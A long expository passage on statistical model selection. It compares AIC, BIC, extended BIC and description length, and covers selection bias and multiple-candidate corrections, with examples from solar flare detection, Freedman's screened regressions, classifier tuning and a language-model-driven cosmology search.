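The highest-scoring detection in AFINO's online catalogue is a flare of 12 May 2013. BIC favoured the pulsation model, with a period of 12.6 seconds, over the plain power law by 451.6 and over the broken power law by 278.2, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 10⁶⁰. Hübner and colleagues noticed that the pulsation was visible for only about 200 seconds of the 2,760-second series, and analysed the parts of the series separately with their own, slightly different models.

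| Part of the series | Lead of pulsation model over plain power law | Lead of broken power law over plain power law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pulsation (1,680 s) | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| During the pulsation (200 s) | 66.8 | −7.8 |
| After the pulsation (880 s) | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Whole series | 465.6 | 175.8 |

If the series were stationary, the evidence from its parts should roughly add up to the evidence from the whole. Hübner and colleagues also computed Bayes factors by numerical integration. The log Bayes factors for the three parts sum to 31.9, while the whole series gives 229.4. The zero-padding formula would predict an even larger lead, about 1,060, but the rest of the flare also contains signal.

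In the first row, which covers the time before the visible pulsation began, BIC still favoured the pulsation model over the plain power law by more than 10, though not at the reported period. It also favoured the pulsation model over the broken power law by 6.3, but the integrated Bayes factor favoured the broken power law. AFINO would not have reported a pulsation here, because it requires the pulsation model to beat both rivals by 10.

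AFINO's goodness-of-fit test did not detect the inflation. Its statistic for the pulsation model was 1.06, where 1 indicates a good fit. Most frequencies in such a spectrum lie far above the pulsation, in the flat noise floor that every model fits well, and they dominate the average. When Hübner and colleagues computed the statistic only for frequencies near the pulsation, it was 0.29, meaning that the fitted curve followed the data more closely than expected if the values were independent. This local test needs at least seven frequencies in the range, and a value near 1 does not rule out the bias.

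The pulsation may not come from the Sun. Other instruments that observed the flare did not record it, and the satellite's own magnetometer showed a similar signature at the time, which suggests an instrumental artefact. The lead of 66.8 in the 200-second stretch is good evidence that the data contain a regular oscillation, but all three models describe only the shape of a spectrum, so they cannot distinguish a pulsating flare from a faulty instrument.

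Hübner and colleagues expected few false detections in AFINO's catalogue because of the blind test and the conservative threshold. This is reasonable for spectra like those in the test, but the bias multiplies the evidence, so some of the survey's 202 detections could be marginal signals with an inflated lead over the other models. Nobody has measured how many. Marginal cases are hard to check because the analyst cannot see by eye where the pulsation begins and ends.

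Shorter windows reduce the problem. Inglis and Hayes (2024), in *Searching for rapid pulsations in solar flare X-ray data*, searched 1,460 flares for pulsations faster than five seconds by running AFINO on overlapping 60-second windows instead of whole flares. They found no strong evidence that such pulsations are widespread. In their simulations, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 almost eliminated detections at the wrong frequency and lost few correct ones. They also warned that the independence assumption does not strictly hold, so readers should treat absolute statements of significance with caution.

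### When the closest wrong model is good enough

A fair defence of BIC is that no model is exactly true, so finding the closest available approximation is useful. In large samples BIC does find it, because the closer model's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the lead's standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The defence holds when the difference in closeness is large enough to detect at the given sample size. In the near-tie above, the better model's expected lead would reach two standard deviations only at about 360,000 observations. Those observations must also carry independent information, which the padded spectra did not.

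The defence also depends on the purpose. Closeness here means average log-likelihood over all the data, which suits someone who wants to predict data of the same kind. Gelman and Rubin accepted the simple model of social mobility on these grounds, but only for overall predictions. AFINO's users want to know whether one component of the model, the bump, corresponds to something in the flare. A model can be the closest of three and still be wrong about that component, as happened when the relaxed version detected pulsations in flares that had none.

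Even for prediction, choosing a single winner can waste information. With 5,009 heads in 10,000 tosses, BIC gives the second coin model a probability of 99.6%, so the predicted probability of heads is almost 0.575. Stacking, which weights models by how well their combined predictions perform, would give the two models nearly equal weights and a predicted probability of about 0.501. Oelrich and colleagues suggested studying stacking because its weights need not concentrate on one model as the sample grows.

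## Finding the true model and predicting well are different aims

An analyst who only wants to predict coin tosses can average two wrong models, but one who wants to know whether a flare pulsates has to decide whether the model of its power spectrum should include a bump. Statisticians call a selection criterion consistent if, given enough data, it finds the right model, and efficient if it predicts nearly as well as the best candidate. BIC is the standard example of a consistent criterion and AIC of an efficient one, but each has its property only under certain conditions.

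### Consistency and efficiency

Ding and colleagues call a selection procedure consistent if the probability that it picks the best candidate approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. The best candidate is usually the smallest model that contains the true process, so the candidate set must include such a model and stay fixed as n grows. An unneeded parameter raises the likelihood-ratio statistic by a chance amount that does not grow with n, while a real effect raises it in proportion to n. BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter eventually exceeds the chance increase but stays far below the increase from a real effect. AIC's penalty stays at 2 per parameter, so AIC keeps adding unneeded parameters in some share of samples, however large the samples are. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) gives the same reason for AIC's failure in factor analysis, which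 explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones.

Burnham and Anderson point out that when the true model is not in the set, BIC converges on what they call the quasi-true model, the smallest of the candidates that come closest to the truth. This holds when the candidates tied for closest are nested. The two coin models were equally close to the truth but not nested, and BIC never converged on either.

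A procedure is efficient if its prediction loss, divided by that of the best candidate, approaches 1. Ding and colleagues first subtract from both losses the loss that even the true distribution would incur. Without that step, almost any sensible choice would count as efficient. For example, if a series depends on its previous two values, the total errors of the two-term and three-term models become indistinguishable in large samples, but the excess error of the two-term model is two-thirds that of the three-term model.

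AIC is efficient when no candidate is true and larger models keep giving better approximations, while BIC is efficient when a candidate of fixed size is true. Ding and colleagues compared the criteria by simulating 100 series of 500 observations from each of three sources. They measured efficiency as the best candidate's excess error divided by the selected model's, so 1 is ideal.

| Source of the series | Efficiency, AIC | Efficiency, BIC | Average terms, AIC | Average terms, BIC |
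|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous three values | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Previous ten values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |
| Moving average, which no finite number of previous values describes exactly | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |

In the second row, the true model was among the candidate models, but AIC still predicted better than BIC. With 500 observations, BIC left out terms that belonged to the true model and were useful for prediction.

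### Error rates for one added predictor

For a single added parameter, AIC and BIC both act as likelihood-ratio tests, and *Sensitivity and specificity of information criteria* (2020) describes BIC as the more conservative. With 100 observations, the larger model is selected when the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2 for AIC, 4.6 for BIC, or 14.6 for BIC with a required lead of 10. The rates below follow from the normal distribution of the estimated slope. The expected z is the true slope divided by the standard error of its estimate.

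| True slope | Observations | AIC adds it | BIC adds it | BIC adds it with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 15.7% | 3.2% | 0.013% |
| Zero | 10,000 | 15.7% | 0.24% | 0.001% |
| Expected z of 2 | 100 | 72% | 44% | 3% |
| The same slope, now with an expected z of 4 | 400 | 99.5% | 94% | 50% |

AIC's false-positive rate does not change with sample size, while BIC's falls toward zero as the sample grows. The tradeoff is that BIC misses more real effects in small samples, including more than half of those with an expected z of 2. With four times as much data, BIC detects these effects almost as often as AIC does.

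*The LMSz method* describes an automated way to draw growth charts for children with rare genetic disorders. In tests on random normal data, AIC chose the correct null model 53% of the time and BIC 97%. On the real data, the AIC models used 74 coefficients across 24 charts and the BIC models used 53, yet the charts were not materially different. The choice of criterion would therefore matter more for interpreting the coefficients than for reading a child's percentile.

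### Why no rule can do both

Yuhong Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved a limit on combining these strengths in regression, which is that no consistent selection rule can be minimax-rate optimal. Minimax-rate optimality is a stricter standard of prediction than efficiency. It requires a method's worst-case error, over all the true slopes considered, to shrink with n as fast as that of the best possible method.

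Including a predictor that has a real effect can still make predictions worse. In the example, one model has only a constant and the other adds a slope. Their prediction error is the squared gap between the fitted and true means, summed over all observations and divided by the noise variance. Estimating the constant adds 1 to the expected error of both models. Estimating the slope adds another 1, while omitting it adds the square of its expected z. If the expected z is 0.5, omitting the slope adds only 0.25, so the smaller model predicts better on average. A selection rule incurs one error or the other, depending on the sample.

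| Rule | Cost if the slope is zero | Cost at an expected z of 2 | Worst case over all slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include the predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIC | 0.57 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| BIC, n = 100 | 0.20 | 2.73 | 2.8 |
| BIC, n = 10,000 | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.2 |
| BIC, n = 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 4.03 | 7.7 |

BIC's worst case keeps growing as the sample size increases because its threshold also grows. BIC predicts worst when slopes lie near the threshold, where it often leaves out a predictor that would have helped. Other consistent rules have the same problem.

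1. A consistent rule must add an irrelevant predictor with a probability that falls to zero as n grows.
2. Data from a slope with an expected z of 3 overlap heavily with data from a slope of zero. If the rule almost never adds the predictor in the second case, it eventually almost never adds it in the first.
3. Each omission then costs 9. The same holds for an expected z of 5, which costs 25, or for any other fixed value, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

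A rule can keep its worst case bounded only if it allows some false positives at every sample size. In this example, always including the predictor has the lowest worst case, but the drawbacks of that policy become large when a pipeline has many predictors.

van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, explain the conflict with a similar decomposition and put BIC's shortfall at a factor of ln n. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends the result to choosing the number of groups in a mixture.

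The worst case allows the slope that causes the problem to shrink as the sample grows. In a real problem the slope is fixed, and BIC eventually includes it as the sample grows. This doesn't help much when the sample size is fixed, because the slope may be near the threshold at that size. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) identifies the parameter values that cause the conflict and shows that one method can both find the true model and predict well in the worst case if the analyst rules those values out in advance.

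### Attempts to combine the strengths

Yang's result leaves room for a rule that is consistent and nearly minimax-rate optimal, or consistent and efficient. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, traced the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* from the previous one or the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits in total prediction error. After that the larger model predicted better, but standard Bayesian averaging kept relying on the simpler one for about another 210,000 characters, until the two models' total errors were equal.

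Their switch distribution puts prior probability on sequences of models instead of single models. One such sequence uses the small model up to some point and then the large one. On the novel, the method switched to the larger model almost as soon as that model began to predict better. They proved that the method is consistent, and that its predictions reach the best possible rate in some problems where no candidate is true. They measured prediction error as a sum over all sample sizes up to n, and suspected that this is why their result does not contradict Yang's.

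van der Pas and Grünwald then tested the method by the ordinary standard, error at a single sample size. For two nested models from a broad class, it missed the best rate by a factor of only ln ln n, which is 2.2 at 10,000 observations, where ln n is 9.2. The much simpler Hannan–Quinn criterion, with a penalty just above 2 ln ln n per parameter, achieves the same rate and is also consistent. At 10,000 observations that penalty is about 4.4, and the criterion adds an irrelevant predictor in about 3.5% of samples. The switch criterion has one further advantage. If the smaller model has no free parameters, it limits false positives even when an analyst keeps collecting data until the result looks good.

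Other methods give up the minimax standard and aim for efficiency whether or not a candidate model is true. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) introduced one for time series, the Bridge criterion, which penalises each added parameter less than the one before and excludes models larger than the one AIC selects. In Ding and colleagues' simulation, its efficiency was 0.93, 0.67 and 0.76 on the three sources, close to the better of AIC and BIC each time. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) instead proposes estimating from the data whether the problem behaves as if a candidate were true, and using the result to choose between AIC and BIC.

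These methods have had little effect on the pipelines described so far, which use AIC, its small-sample version, BIC or a marginal likelihood. Van Erven and colleagues warned that the switch distribution, as they defined it, does not suit problems where the number of models grows exponentially, such as choosing a subset of many predictors.

### The case for AIC

Burnham and Anderson think real effects taper, with a few large, many small, and almost none exactly zero, so the number worth estimating rises with the sample size. BIC's consistency assumes a fixed true model, which they consider unrealistic for most data. If every effect is non-zero, the quasi-true model is the largest candidate, and at realistic sample sizes BIC usually selects a much smaller one.

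One simulation study compared the predictions of models chosen by AICc and BIC, using body measurements of 252 men. The outcome depended on between one and 13 of the measurements, with effects that ranged from 11 standard errors down to almost nothing. For each of the 13 versions, the researchers drew 10,000 samples and fitted all 8,192 possible regressions. With one real effect, the squared prediction error of the model chosen by AICc was 2.5 times that of the model chosen by BIC. The two errors were about equal with four effects, and AICc's was 20 to 28% lower with six or more. Under both criteria, averaging predictions across models was always more accurate than using the single best model, and it narrowed the gap between AICc and BIC.

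Burnham and Anderson also argue that BIC is no more Bayesian than AIC. BIC values convert to model probabilities only if every model has equal prior probability, and AIC values convert too under a different prior. For a single added parameter, the AIC prior favours the larger model by a factor of √n/e, which is 3.7 to 1 with 100 observations and 37 to 1 with 10,000. They defend a prior that depends on n because larger samples can support more parameters. However, such a prior reflects which model is worth fitting rather than which is likely to be true, since the prior probability that a drug works should not rise because the trial enrolled more patients.

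### The case for BIC

Raftery argues for BIC as a way to measure evidence for hypotheses, including evidence that an effect is absent. As the sample grows, BIC can favour the smaller model by a larger margin, whereas AIC can never favour it by more than 2 points per omitted parameter, even with a million observations and an estimated slope of exactly zero.

Consistency also matters when a false positive is expensive. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers who must decide which genes to study in costly experiments. AIC may select many genes with effects too small to confirm in a follow-up, and BIC protects against this.

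van Erven and colleagues "strongly disagree" with the usual argument that consistency, the guarantee of finding the true model, can be ignored because that model is seldom among the candidate models. Scientists often ask whether an outcome depends on a particular variable at all, and some variables really are irrelevant. Gelman and Rubin doubt that coefficients in social science are ever exactly zero. Their doubt is more persuasive for surveys of human behaviour than for a screen of thousands of genes, most of which may have nothing to do with the disease. So whether exact zeros are plausible depends on the field and on how the candidate variables were chosen.

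Geyer advises using BIC if one assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and AIC otherwise. This rule is a reasonable start, but it can fail for prediction, as it did with the ten-term series.

### Pipelines told only to find the best model

An instruction to "find the best model" doesn't specify whether the aim is to find the true model or to predict well, so the choice of criterion determines the aim. Hyndman and Khandakar's forecasting function uses AICc by default, which suits forecasting. The Automatic Statistician uses BIC. *RobustiPy*, a software library that fits many versions of a regression, calculates AIC, BIC and the Hannan–Quinn criterion for each version and can report the minimum of each criterion, which may belong to three different models. A user or agent that reports one of these models has chosen an aim, perhaps without noticing.

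Switching from AIC to BIC lowers both the false-positive rate and the chance of detecting a real effect. Reports normally include neither rate, and Cheng and Sterner (2024) note in *Error Statistics Using the Akaike and Bayesian Information Criteria* that existing selection methods give biologists only indirect control over false positives.

Requiring a BIC lead of 10 guards even more strongly against false positives. That may be right for a claim of discovery, but it is a poor rule for forecasting. At an expected z of 2 and 100 observations, its prediction loss is 4.04, slightly worse than the 4 from always leaving the predictor out. The rule adds the predictor in only 3% of samples, and in those samples noise roughly doubles the estimated slope.

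## Searching many candidates with a fixed threshold

BIC's penalty depends on the number of parameters in a model and the number of observations, but not on how many other models the software tried. BIC adds a penalty of ln n for a predictor whether an analyst named it in advance or a program picked it as the best of 10,000. A BIC lead of 10 is therefore much weaker evidence for the program's predictor.

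### How often noise wins

Suppose the candidates for the 100 observations in the earlier example are the constant-only model and m alternatives, each of which adds a different predictor. The predictors are independent of one another and unrelated to the outcome. Each alternative has a better BIC than the constant-only model in 3.2% of datasets. With m = 20, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.968²⁰, or 48%.

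| Irrelevant candidates | At least one beats the constant-only model | At least one leads by more than 10 | Median lead of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.013% | −4.2 |
| 20 | 48% | 0.3% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 96% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 11.2 |

When all 1,000 candidates are noise, the typical winner still has "strong" evidence on Raftery's scale. A threshold of 10 works well for a short list, but with 10,000 candidates it fails in most datasets.

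A larger sample reduces the risk of a false lead only slowly, because the chance that a single irrelevant candidate leads by at least 10 BIC points falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Searching ten times as many candidates therefore roughly cancels the benefit of a sample 100 times larger. With 10,000 observations, at least one of 10,000 irrelevant candidates still leads by 10 or more in 11% of datasets.

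### Freedman's screened regressions

David Freedman demonstrated the problem for ordinary regression in his 1983 paper *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors.

1. Regress the outcome on all 50 predictors. R² was 0.50, but the overall p-value was 0.53, and only one coefficient was significant at the 5% level.
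2. Keep the 15 predictors whose p-values were below 0.25.
3. Regress the outcome on those 15 alone. R² was 0.36, the overall p-value was 0.0005, and six coefficients were significant at the 5% level.

The tests in step 3 assume that someone chose the 15 predictors without looking at the data. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, quote Freedman's warning that uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". They add that most methods that pick a single best model from a small sample behave similarly, so stepwise selection is not the real cause. The selected coefficients are also biased away from zero.

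BIC would have rejected Freedman's final model in favor of the constant-only model. An R² of 0.36 corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 45, which is 24 less than the penalty of 69 for 15 predictors. But a search guided by BIC could have stopped at a smaller model. With 50 irrelevant predictors, at least one of the one-predictor models has a lower BIC than the constant-only model in about 80% of datasets. The penalty therefore protects much better against a large model made of noise than against a small one chosen from a long list.

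### Overfitting the selection criterion

Replacing BIC with cross-validation or a marginal likelihood does not remove the problem. Any criterion computed from a finite sample is partly noise, and a long enough search will pick a model that scores well partly by chance. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed this with classifiers whose hyperparameters, such as how quickly predictions change with each input, come from an outer search.

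They simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each. For each dataset, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to minimise the four-fold cross-validation error. On average, that error fell throughout the search, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, one with a single scale for all the input variables and a more flexible one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simpler one as a special case, so with ideal tuning it could never be worse. It had the lower cross-validation error on 11 datasets but the higher test error on ten, and its test error was significantly lower on only one.

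Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, choosing the scales that maximised the marginal likelihood. The flexible version had the higher marginal likelihood on all 13 datasets and the higher test error on nine. In the three examples below, the third column is twice the gain in log marginal likelihood, to match the BIC scale. The last column is the penalty BIC would apply to the extra scales.

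| Dataset | Training points | Lead of the flexible version | Test error, single scale | Test error, separate scales | BIC penalty for the extra scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 11.3 | 16.7% | 19.8% | 61.6 |
| Ringnorm | 400 | 59.8 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 113.8 |
| Image | 1,300 | 162.3 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 121.9 |

Every lead exceeds 10, yet the flexible version predicted worse on two of the three datasets. Subtracting the BIC penalty would have favored the better version each time. This supports the Automatic Statistician's use of BIC on top of the marginal likelihood, at least when the search adds many hyperparameters. However, the penalty doesn't account for how many kernels the search tried.

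A search can also bias the error rate that a pipeline reports for the model it selects. Some researchers tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the tuning inside every fold, the estimated error was higher on all 13 datasets. For breast cancer it was 27.5% rather than 26.3%. The gap was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms. Another common shortcut, reusing the median settings from five splits of the data, made one of three equally good classifiers look significantly better than the others.

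### Corrections as priors over models

Bayes' theorem can account for the number of candidate models through their prior probabilities. BIC gives every model the same prior probability, so with 1,000 one-predictor candidates, the constant-only model starts with a probability of about 0.1%, as if the analyst were almost certain that some predictor matters.

A more cautious analyst might give the constant-only model a prior probability of one half and divide the other half equally among the m candidates. Each candidate then has prior odds of 1 to m against the constant-only model, which subtracts 2 ln m from its BIC lead over that model.

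| Candidates | Correction, 2 ln m | Uncorrected lead needed for a corrected lead of 10 | Datasets in which an irrelevant candidate still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 23.8 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 28.4 | 1.6% |

In the last column, any positive corrected lead counts, again with 100 observations. With 1,000 candidates, the correction reduces a lead of 10 to −3.8. It also makes real effects harder to find. A predictor with an expected z of 4 beats the constant-only model in 97% of samples under ordinary BIC, but in only 39% with the correction for 1,000 candidates.

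When models can contain several predictors, equal prior probabilities favour larger models because there are more of them. With 1,000 predictors there are 1,000 models with one predictor and 499,500 with two, so BIC's prior makes a two-predictor model about 500 times as probable as a one-predictor model before anyone sees the data. Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, call ordinary BIC too liberal in such cases. Their extended BIC is

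EBIC = −2 ln L + k ln n + 2γ ln C(p, j)

where p is the number of available predictors, j is the number in the model, and C(p, j) is the number of models of that size. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary BIC, and setting it to 1 gives every model size the same total prior probability. With γ = 1 and 1,000 predictors, the extra penalty is 13.8 for a model with one predictor and 26.2 for a model with two.

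Unlike BIC, EBIC can be consistent even when the candidate set grows with the sample. According to Chen and Chen's *Adaptive EBIC and its application to genome-wide association studies*, this requires γ to exceed 1 − 1/(2κ) if the number of predictors p grows like n^κ. When there are about as many predictors as observations, γ must exceed 0.5.

They applied the method to 233 people and 1,414 genetic markers, looking for markers related to the activity of one gene. Ordinary BIC selected 20 markers. At γ = 0.5 the criterion selected eight, and a simulation suggested that 44% of these were false discoveries. At γ = 1 it selected two, with an estimated false discovery rate of 7%, and at γ = 1.5 it selected none. The result therefore depends heavily on γ, which the user still has to choose.

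*Selection Consistency of EBIC for GLIM with Non-canonical Links* (2011) describes a modified BIC, a related criterion that assumes a binomial prior on the number of predictors. The analyst in effect states how many real effects to expect, and expecting five among 1,000 adds about 10.6 to the penalty for each predictor. Foygel and Drton (2010) extended EBIC to networks of variables, where the candidates are possible links between pairs. Their criterion adds 4γ ln p per link because the number of pairs grows roughly as p².

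### Description length

Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well as its parameter values, so there is no fixed list of predictors to count. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) scores each formula by the length of the message needed to transmit the data using that formula. The message, measured in nats (natural-log units), has three parts.

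1. The formula. If its tree has s nodes filled from b distinct symbols, there are bˢ possibilities, and naming one takes s ln b nats.
2. The parameter values, each rounded to the precision that minimises the total length. This part grows by ½ ln n per parameter, as BIC's penalty does before doubling.
3. The data, given the fitted formula. This takes −ln L nats.

A formula with five nodes and four distinct symbols is one of 1,024 possibilities, so it takes 6.9 nats to specify. Doubled to match the BIC scale, that is 13.9, almost the same as the correction for 1,000 equally plausible candidates. Desmond shows that the description length is approximately a Bayesian score with a prior that favours short formulas.

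Desmond's program generates every formula up to a set size, so it cannot miss one by chance. Computing time limits that size, because searching formulas with up to ten nodes takes about 200 processor-hours and the time grows exponentially with size.

Desmond used it to look for the equation that best describes how fast the universe has expanded. With 32 measurements from galaxies, 38 formulas scored better than the standard Friedmann equation, and with 1,590 supernovae, 36 did. The best formulas beat it by 7.1 and 4.9 nats, or 14.2 and 9.8 on the BIC scale. Desmond did not conclude that the standard equation was wrong. The best formulas were shorter and behaved almost identically over the range of the data, and when data are limited, the penalty for a formula's complexity outweighs small differences in fit. A similar search on galaxy dynamics did not favour formulas with the correct behaviour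 at low accelerations, even when Desmond's team had simulated the data from such a formula.

The prior can also favour physically implausible formulas. For the energy field thought to have driven the universe's earliest expansion, the data consist of only three numbers, and one of the best-scoring formulas had four nested exponentials. Desmond's team replaced the prior with one trained on published theories, and the top-scoring formulas became more physically plausible. Correcting for the size of the search therefore also means judging which candidates were plausible to begin with.

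### When nobody knows the number of candidates

The number of candidates, m, is hard to define in an open-ended search. Counting only the fitted models gives too low a value when each step depends on earlier results. Forward selection with 20 predictors fits at most 211 models, for which the correction 2 ln m is 10.7, but it can end at any of about a million subsets, for which the correction is 27.7. A language model that reads earlier scores before writing its next candidate also chooses from far more models than it fits, and nobody can list them. It may also have learned from papers that analysed the same data, in which case its first proposal already benefits from other people's searches.

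Correcting for the full number of candidates is too strict when many of them are similar. If 1,000 predictors consist of 50 groups of near-copies, noise has only about 50 separate chances to produce a false selection, and the appropriate correction is about 7.8 instead of 13.8. Correlation also makes it harder to identify the right candidate. In one of Chen and Chen's simulations, with 200 observations and 1,000 predictors, the false discovery rate at γ = 1 rose from 4% to 15% when neighbouring predictors were strongly correlated.

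### CosmoAgent

Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues (2026) faced all these difficulties in *CosmoAgent* when they searched for alternatives to the standard cosmology, in which constant dark energy drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. They tested alternatives against the distances of 1,820 supernovae and 13 measurements of how galaxies cluster. The search repeats four steps.

1. Ordinary code assembles a list of permitted theories from 141 mathematical terms.
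2. A language model picks one from the list, using a summary of earlier results.
3. Ordinary code derives the equations of that theory, rejects it if the equations misbehave, and otherwise fits its parameters.
4. The code computes AIC and uses the result to rank later proposals and guide their parameter values.

Eight language models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, each proposed 1,000 theories. Of the 8,000 proposals, 1,099 had a lower AIC than the standard cosmology, ranging from one for Claude Sonnet 5 to 210 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The theory with the lowest AIC, from the Kimi K3 search, added two parameters and lowered −2 ln L by 7.3. AIC's penalty for two parameters is 4, so the theory's AIC was 3.3 lower than the standard cosmology's. BIC's penalty is 2 ln 1,833, or 15.0, so its BIC was 7.7 higher. The lowest-AIC theory from each of the other seven searches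 also had a higher BIC than the standard cosmology.

The 1,099 successes are not separate discoveries. The best theories from seven of the eight searches reduce to the same well-known theory, in which a slowly changing field drives the acceleration. Those seven searches produced 869 proposals in that family. The Claude Sonnet 5 search also counted two versions of one theory as different. One version had a redundant parameter, which made its AIC 2 points too high and hid its better fit.

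Alexander and colleagues also fitted a standard formula that lets dark energy change over time. It too has two extra parameters, and its AIC lead was 3.2, so searching through thousands of proposals improved the lead by less than 0.2. If an analyst had chosen this formula before seeing the data, its likelihood-ratio statistic of 7.2 would give a p-value of about 0.03.

They also ran several controls. Negative leads in the table favour the standard cosmology.

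| Search | Proposals | Best AIC lead | BIC lead of the same theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, real data | 8,000 | 3.3 | −7.7 |
| Random proposals, real data | 1,000 | −3.9 | −15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with feedback, real data | 250 | 3.2 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without feedback, real data | 250 | −0.7 | −11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with feedback, simulated data | 250 | −2.7 | −13.7 |

None of the random proposals beat the standard cosmology, so the guided searches were better at finding low AIC values. This does not show that the low values reflect real physics, because a search that learns from its scores should also be better at exploiting noise. The feedback also guided the parameter fits, so some of the advantage may come from better optimisation rather than better theories, and each control was run only once.

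For the last row, which tests the role of chance, Alexander and colleagues simulated one dataset from the standard cosmology and searched it with 250 proposals. The best theory lowered −2 ln L by only 1.3, and none had a lower AIC than the standard cosmology. This is reassuring, but one null dataset without a false alarm is compatible with almost any false-alarm rate. The test was also easier to pass because the pipeline never ran its most thorough parameter scan on the simulated data. That scan runs only when a fit reaches −2 ln L below 1,638, on a scale that omits constants, and the best theory on the simulated data reached about 1,806.

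For these reasons, Alexander and colleagues assign no significance to the best AIC value and do not claim evidence against the standard cosmology. They note that neither AIC nor BIC corrects for the search over candidates, and they suggest description length as a future criterion. A correction would not change the BIC result, since it would only widen the standard cosmology's lead. It could reverse the AIC result, because the correction for just six equally plausible theories would be 3.6, more than the whole gain.

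A proper calibration would repeat the full search on many simulated datasets and record how often the best theory gains 3.3 or more. The original benchmark used about 53 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), so 100 repetitions would use more than five billion.

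## Estimates and tests after a model has been selected

A pipeline normally reports the selected model's estimates, standard errors and p-values alongside its BIC lead. These figures are subject to selection bias because the model was selected using the same data. Comparing many models makes the bias worse, but it can be severe even when the software compares only two.

### How much a winning estimate overstates the effect

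Suppose the constant-only model and the predictor model are compared on 100 observations, and the true slope is two standard errors from zero. Without selection, the estimated slope is correct on average. But the predictor model leads by at least 10 BIC points only if the estimate is at least 3.82 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 3% of samples. In those samples, noise has inflated the estimate to at least 1.9 times the true slope, and to 2.1 times on average.

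The table repeats the calculation for other rules. The last column shows how often the ordinary 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains the true slope among samples in which the rule adds the predictor.

| Rule | Observations | Samples that add the predictor | Average estimate, as a multiple of the truth | Intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
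| AIC | 100 | 72% | 1.2 | 96% |
| BIC, any lead | 100 | 44% | 1.4 | 94% |
| BIC, lead above 10 | 100 | 3% | 2.1 | 27% |
| BIC, lead above 10 | 400 | 50% | 1.2 | 95% |

When the sample is too small for real effects to pass the threshold comfortably, a stricter threshold exaggerates them more. The selected model's output does not show this exaggeration. In the third row, the typical estimate from a selected model is 4.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00003. Yet a repeat of the study with 100 new observations would have only a 3% chance of producing another BIC lead of at least 10 and a 52% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05.

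The same bias, known as the winner's curse, arises when software reports the largest of several estimates. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this case with ordinary 90% confidence intervals. The interval for the largest estimate contained the true value in 89% of datasets when the signal was strong, 78% when it was moderate, and under 1% when there was no signal.

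### Why ordinary p-values fail

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst would have reported the test whatever its result. With 100 observations, BIC keeps a single predictor only if its p-value is below 0.032. If the true slope is zero, the reported p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.032 instead of between 0 and 1. A reported value of 0.01 is unremarkable, since 31% of the irrelevant predictors that BIC keeps have a p-value that low.

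Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, called the routine failure to account for selection "a quiet scandal". In one of his examples, a procedure picks the best four of 75 irrelevant, uncorrelated predictors, and all four are significant at the 10% level in 95% of runs.

Breiman also simulated 600 observations with 40 irrelevant predictors and chose models with Mallows's C<sub>p</sub>, a close relative of AIC for regression. The estimated prediction error of the chosen models averaged −9.3, although this kind of error cannot be negative, and their true error averaged 22.6. Breiman's alternative, the little bootstrap, adds noise to the outcome, reruns the whole selection many times, and uses the results to correct the estimated error. The models selected this way had an average error of 1.8. He concluded that AIC, BIC and similar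 criteria are highly biased in finite samples because they do not account for selection.

Standard errors can also be too small. Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2018) attribute the failure of ordinary inference after selection to overfitting. When the chosen predictors fit some of the noise, the noise looks smaller than it is. In Freedman's final regression on random numbers, the estimated noise variance would be about three-quarters of its true value.

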